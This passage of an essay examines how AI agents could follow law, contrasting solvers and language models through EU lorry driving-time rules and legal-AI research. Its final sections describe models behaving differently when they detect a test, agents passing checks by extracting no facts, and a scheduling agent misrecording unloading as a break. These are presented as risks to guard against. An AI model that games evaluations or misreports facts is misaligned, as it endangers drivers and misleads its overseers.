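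Consistency is worth less when the rule is wrong, as it was in Robodebt. But the scheme's uniformity made the error easier to prove, because lawyers could challenge the income averaging itself rather than having to show that many separate judgments were wrong.

Speed matters when an agent has to compare many plans. If a solver takes 30 milliseconds per plan, it can check 10,000 plans in five minutes. A language model that needs ten seconds to read the rules and each plan would take about 28 hours, unless its owner pays to run many copies at once.

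These arguments mostly concern different kinds of rules. A rule about total hours may need to be tested against 10,000 plans, but applying it doesn't require a model to judge fairness. A requirement of good faith doesn't need testing at that scale. The arguments conflict when a single regulation contains both exact limits and an exception that requires judgment.

### A lorry driver's Friday

EU Regulation 561/2006, which limits the driving time of lorry and coach drivers, is such a regulation. Suppose an AI agent plans the trips of a haulage firm. Simplified, the main limits are:

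```
each day           9 hours of driving, or 10 on up to two days a week
each week          56 hours
any two weeks      90 hours in total
without a break    4.5 hours, followed by a break of 45 minutes
```

Marta, one of the firm's drivers, drove 46 hours last week. This week she drove 9, 10, 10 and 9 hours from Monday to Thursday, which makes 38. The agent's plan for Friday gives her a trip with 7 hours of driving:

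| Limit | Total with the trip | Maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 7 | 9 | within the limit |
| This week | 38 + 7 = 45 | 56 | within the limit |
| Two weeks | 46 + 45 = 91 | 90 | one hour too many |

A solver rejects the plan and can calculate that Marta has 6 hours left. The check needs very little human judgment because a device in the lorry called a tachograph records when she drives. A solver will also catch a break split in the wrong order. Marta may take 15 minutes and then 30, but not 30 and then 15, although both add up to 45.

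Even here, the encoding has to match the regulation's definition of a break, which is a period for recuperation in which the driver does no other work. If it treats any 45 minutes without driving as a break, the agent could schedule Marta's breaks for when she unloads the lorry. The plan would pass the solver's check, but Marta would go all week without a proper break.

The agent now gives Marta a trip of 5.5 hours and plans her break at a lorry park she should reach after 4 hours and 15 minutes. When she gets there, the police have just closed it because of a fire. She can reach an unlit lay-by 10 minutes further on within the limit, but driving to a guarded lorry park 25 minutes further on would put her 10 minutes over it.

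Article 12 of the regulation lets a driver depart from the limits to reach a suitable stopping place. She may do so only as far as the safety of people, the vehicle or its load requires, and only if she doesn't endanger road safety. She must write down the reason by the time she arrives.

Marta should probably stop at the lay-by if she is carrying gravel. If she is carrying medicines worth 400,000 euros, protecting the load is a good reason to continue to the guarded park, provided she is still alert. The answer is less clear if the load is worth 20,000 euros and thieves have been active in the area. Article 12 contains no number that would settle this, and a programmer who added one would be making law for the firm's drivers.

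In 1995 the EU's Court of Justice held that a driver can't rely on the Article 12 exception, then part of an earlier regulation, for reasons known before the journey began. If the agent had received notice on Thursday that the lorry park would be closed, it should have planned another stop. The firm must organize its drivers' work so that they can comply, so the agent should never plan to rely on Article 12, and this rule is easy to encode.

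A 2020 amendment combines both kinds of rule. In exceptional circumstances, a driver may exceed the daily and weekly limits by up to an hour, and in some cases two, to get home or back to base for a weekly rest. The 90-hour limit still applies. A solver can check the hours, but someone has to judge whether circumstances such as a traffic jam are exceptional.

### Dividing the work between models, solvers and people

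When the agent plans schedules for Marta's firm, a solver should block any that exceed a limit. On the road, the same check should only warn her, because software that stopped the lorry after exactly four and a half hours could leave it on a motorway. A language model can read the closure notice, compare the stopping places and draft the note that Article 12 requires, but the decision is Marta's, because the regulation gives the exception to the driver, and because she can see the road and knows how tired she is.

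Workshop participants raised a related worry about law-following agents in general, that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support. In Marta's case the legislature foresaw the problem and wrote an exception. Where a legislature hasn't done so, a strict agent will apply the rule even when a police officer would have overlooked the violation.

Jurayj and colleagues tested a hybrid system for tax law that accepted an answer only if two methods agreed. When GPT-4.1's own calculation had to match the result from handmade rules, the system got 47 tax bills right and none wrong, and left 53 for a professional. That would suit a tax office with enough staff to handle the remaining cases, but not a firm that needs a decision about every trip.

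*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that imitates a criminal trial. One model extracts facts and relevant statutes from the case file as a prosecutor would, and another as a defence lawyer would. A third model translates both versions into logic, and a solver checks which Chinese criminal statutes apply. If the formulas contradict each other, the solver identifies the smallest conflicting group, and the models revise it up to three times before a person steps in. Finally, a model writes the verdict.

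In one example, Gong Qiang sold 2 grams of methamphetamine and six tablets to an acquaintance. The solver ruled out the three heavier penalty ranges, leaving imprisonment of up to three years. The system then proposed two years and a fine of 10,000 yuan, while the court had imposed 14 months and 11,000 yuan. Both prison terms lie within the range, so logic can't determine which is better. Readers should be able to tell which part of the system's answer a solver checked and which part a model chose.

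Using two opposed models is a good way to bring out facts that one might miss. The loop of revisions is riskier because it can make the formulas consistent without establishing what happened. If the prosecutor's model generates a statement that a sale took place and the defence's model generates the opposite, dropping either statement removes the contradiction, but only evidence can show which is true. Models also translated the statutes, so the solver's proof is no more reliable than those translations.

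*Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic* (Wang and Gilpin, 2026) suggests asking a lawyer as little as possible. When the solver can't settle a question, the system looks for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle it and asks whether the law or the context supports them. For the confidentiality agreement, it could ask whether the parties meant the purpose of disclosure to be one stated in the agreement. It could similarly ask Marta's dispatcher whether the lay-by is unsafe for this load. The nationality program also attached open conditions to its answers, but a language model can find the missing condition in ordinary text and phrase it for someone who doesn't read code.

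This works only if the system detects that an assumption is missing. If the translation adds the assumption without flagging it, the solver has no gap to query. Comparing several encodings, as Vernie and Grabmair do, could expose some of these additions.

All these designs also assume that the model tries to describe the facts correctly. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critique of the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues, Hernandez Delgado (2025) doubts that developers can count on this. Experiments have shown models behaving well when they recognize a test and differently otherwise. An agent could therefore learn to appear law-abiding during evaluation without reliably following the law in use.

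A solver offers less protection against this than it seems to, because it applies the rules to the facts it receives without verifying them. In the GDPR experiment described earlier, some agents got the expected "no" by extracting no facts at all. A scheduling agent whose training rewards fast deliveries could learn to record Marta's unloading as a break. The firm should therefore take driving times from the tachograph and ask Marta about her breaks, rather than rely on the agent's summary. With independent facts, the solver can enforce the 90-hour limit even if the agent is untrustworthy, but it can't do the same for Article 12, where the outcome may depend on how the agent describes the lay-by.

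Hernandez Delgado also sees a dilemma in whether an agent should follow the letter or the spirit of the law. An agent that follows only the letter will look for the nearest strategy that the wording doesn't block. To follow the spirit, it has to work out the purpose of each rule. In her view, that brings back the problem of giving AI systems the right values, which law-following was supposed to avoid.

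Encodings are especially likely to follow only the letter of the law, as the unloading break shows. But the other half of the dilemma is overstated, because the driving-time regulation lists its purposes: fair competition, better working conditions and road safety. An agent that checks whether a break lets Marta recover is applying one of these purposes, and needs no general theory of human values. The purposes can still conflict, for example when a longer stop makes the road safer but keeps Marta from getting home that night. The firm could decide beforehand which purpose its agent should put first, but it would then be interpreting the regulation for all its drivers, and a court might disagree.
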